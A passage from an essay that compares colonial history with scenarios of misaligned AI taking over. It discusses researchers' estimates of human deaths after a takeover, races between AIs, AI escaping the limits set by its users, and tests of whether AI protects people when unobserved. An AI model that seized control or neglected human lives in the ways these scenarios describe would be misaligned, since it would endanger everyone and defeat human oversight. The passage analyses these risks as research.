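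The colonial record also gives reason to doubt that negotiating with AI systems would protect people. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, but nobody hires one because ants can't understand an offer. People could understand an offer from an AI system, but Native nations also understood the offers made to them. The Plains nations signed treaties that reserved the remaining bison for them, and within about fifteen years there were no herds left to hunt.

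Some treaties did last, and the Navajo still live on land they recovered in 1868. On the whole, the record fits Salib and Goldstein's own condition that trade protects the weaker side only while the stronger side needs something from it or would lose a lot by fighting.

### What it costs to spare people

Care was often cheap in the colonial cases. A few helpers kept almost all the newly contacted Aché alive in 1978 and 1979. Famine relief cost more, but it worked in Bihar in 1873–74.

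A very powerful AI would give up far less by keeping people alive, and several researchers think this changes the argument. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, the researcher Paul Christiano challenges Soares to estimate what an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Keeping the Earth liveable might delay its expansion by about a month, which is one part in twelve billion for a system planning to use those resources over a billion years. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people already spend far more than that on strangers, wild animals and gods they doubt exist. So even a slight concern for people would outweigh the gain from killing them.

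Soares replies that his post covers only an AI with no concern for people. He thinks giving an AI even a little of the right concern is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He also thinks an AI that is somewhat fond of something like people might replace them with improved copies, which he counts as killing them.

Yudkowsky's position is closer to Christiano's than it looks, because both think an AI could keep humans alive with a tiny share of its resources. They disagree about whether it would care at all. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant his comparison with Bernard Arnault narrowly. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something if he wanted to, but his wealth has little to do with whether he wants to.

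The researcher Carl Shulman argues that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die is therefore misleading if survival under AI rule is fairly likely. He compares this to climate activists saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Shulman also doubts that an AI would need to kill people to stop them building a rival, because several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people use to stay alive.

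Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI takes over, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25 percent. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the extinction risk, the takeover itself for about 5, and systems that aim to kill people or change them beyond recognition for 4.

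These figures depend heavily on a guess that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at 85 percent, counting both the AI's own concern and anything others who care, possibly including aliens, might offer it in return. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves a chance of about 70 percent that it exists and is enough. He also allows for stronger motives and for the possibility that AIs don't expand quickly, which lowers his estimate of the chance that expansion kills a large share of people to about 25 percent. One reader of the notes put the chance of even slight concern at 10 to 15 percent, which would cut the 70 percent to about 10.

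Greenblatt lists three ways a slight motive could fail:

1. The AI is impatient, so a month's delay costs it a lot.
2. Several AIs are racing one another, and any that stops to protect people falls behind.
3. Protecting people is such a low priority that the AI never gets round to it.

Colonial history has examples close to the last two. When Lewis Cass limited vaccination on the upper Missouri, the vaccine existed and Congress had already approved money for vaccination. In Fiji, nobody had set up a quarantine. These officials gave far more than a trillionth of their concern to the people who died, but they still didn't take cheap precautions. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities, but thinks AI systems might be better.

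The race between AIs resembles the Bengal famine of 1943. Britain could have spared the grain in peacetime, but in wartime every ship was also needed elsewhere. Christiano thinks such a race is the most likely way for people to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' advantage matters far more to one side in a war than to a whole civilisation.

Colonial evidence can't settle the dispute about price, because no colonial ruler faced a price this low. A billionth of a £50 million government budget is one shilling, and officials who refused to spend a noticeable part of their revenue might well have spent that.

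### Who can object

Colonial rulers had to answer to people like themselves. Montesinos and Las Casas could appeal to a king who shared their religion, Cornish could write to his own superiors, and members of parliament could embarrass a minister. These efforts succeeded only in part and usually late, and some protections, like Earl Grey's rule on Aboriginal hunting, had hardly anyone to enforce them.

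An AI would share no religion or family ties with its critics. It might share some of their values, because developers train current systems on human writing and try to make them considerate. If that worked, the AI would not be indifferent and the comparison would no longer apply. If it failed, the critics would need some way to compel the AI, and they would be in a weaker position than Grey was.

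The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will be an independent actor of this kind. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against viewing AI as humanlike and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI causes benefits and harms when people put it to use, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to intervene. It also argues that most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so the system could not remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard.

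If they are right, AI itself is not the indifferent actor, and the colonial comparison applies instead to the people who own and use it. Those people could neglect others for profit, but they would live under the same laws as their critics.

The history of colonial companies gives some reason to doubt that outside limits hold on their own. James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a catalogue of historical parallels to thirteen ways AI could go wrong, includes the British East India Company. The company began with a charter to trade and acquired an army, tax revenue and its own laws long before Britain formally ruled India. Its history is a warning about any organisation that gains its own income and armed force, but it doesn't show that an AI system could do the same.

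The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, disputes most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rapid technical progress with slow effects on society, so more capable models do not settle the dispute. Evidence against them would be AI systems escaping limits set by the organisations that use them.

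### Whether anyone is left

Some peoples survived because colonisers did not reach everywhere. The Hitnü went back to the forest, where ranchers did not follow them, and many Amazonian societies were too remote for settlers to bother with. Epidemics also ended on their own, which gave survivors a chance to recover.

Little of this would carry over to the fast expansion that MIRI describes, in which waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable and leaves no forest to return to. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only slight concern might destroy the oceans and the living world but keep people alive in a shelter. Yudkowsky and Soares do not find such possibilities reassuring. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on their book's website, they compare them to the hope that a genius doctor will save someone who drinks poison but leave them paralysed.

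The gradual scenarios are closer to the colonial cases because some people could keep land and political rights. But competition for land does not end on its own as a measles epidemic does. If data centre owners can always outbid farmers for land, the pressure on people eases only when someone limits it.

Colonial history therefore supports expecting enormous losses with survivors more than it supports expecting extinction. Even the Taíno, who disappeared from official lists, left descendants. This offers little reassurance about AI, because many of the survivors lived thanks to refuges, immunity or a change of government, and an AI takeover might leave none of these.

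### An analogy for any conclusion

Anyone arguing that the strong destroy the weak can always find examples. Miller's catalogue contains the colonisation of Australia, the conquests of Mexico and Peru, the Norman conquest of England and the rabbits that overran Australia, all chosen because they fit the argument. Someone arguing the opposite could list the jellyfish and plankton that people have mostly left alone. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his conquest stories may be suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

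*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) suggests estimating the risk by starting from past cases, even though nothing quite like superhuman AI has existed. That works only if the choice of cases doesn't depend on how they ended, but the colonial disasters are famous because so many people died. The closest thing to a neutral sample is the list of Amazonian epidemics, which still misses some of the mildest outbreaks and some of the deadliest. The five groups of colonial cases also aren't independent, because the same few European states were behind most of them.

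The comparison is more useful as a narrow claim that evidence could contradict. The claim is that when a strong actor profits from the resources weaker people live on and gives their lives little weight, it will often kill many of them unintentionally, unless it needs them or someone stops it.

If newly reached peoples had died at the same rate under careful and careless rulers, the deaths would be evidence about germs, not indifference. That may be true of the first outbreaks in central Mexico. But the deaths of the Yora after their helpers left, and the gap in deaths between Bihar in 1874 and Madras in 1877, suggest that care made a difference, though the droughts differed. The claim about indifference would also fail if most of the killing were deliberate, as it may have been in Queensland. It would be weakened if historians found several cases in which a much stronger power wanted a people's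 land, did not need their labour, faced no resistance or outside law, and still left them to live on it for generations.

Historical evidence can't show whether an AI would give any weight to people's welfare. Researchers could learn more by giving AI systems control of something valuable in situations unlike their training. They could then see whether the systems will give up part of their goal to protect people when they believe nobody is checking. If the systems reliably did, and kept doing so as they became more capable, the comparison with colonial rule would be much weaker.
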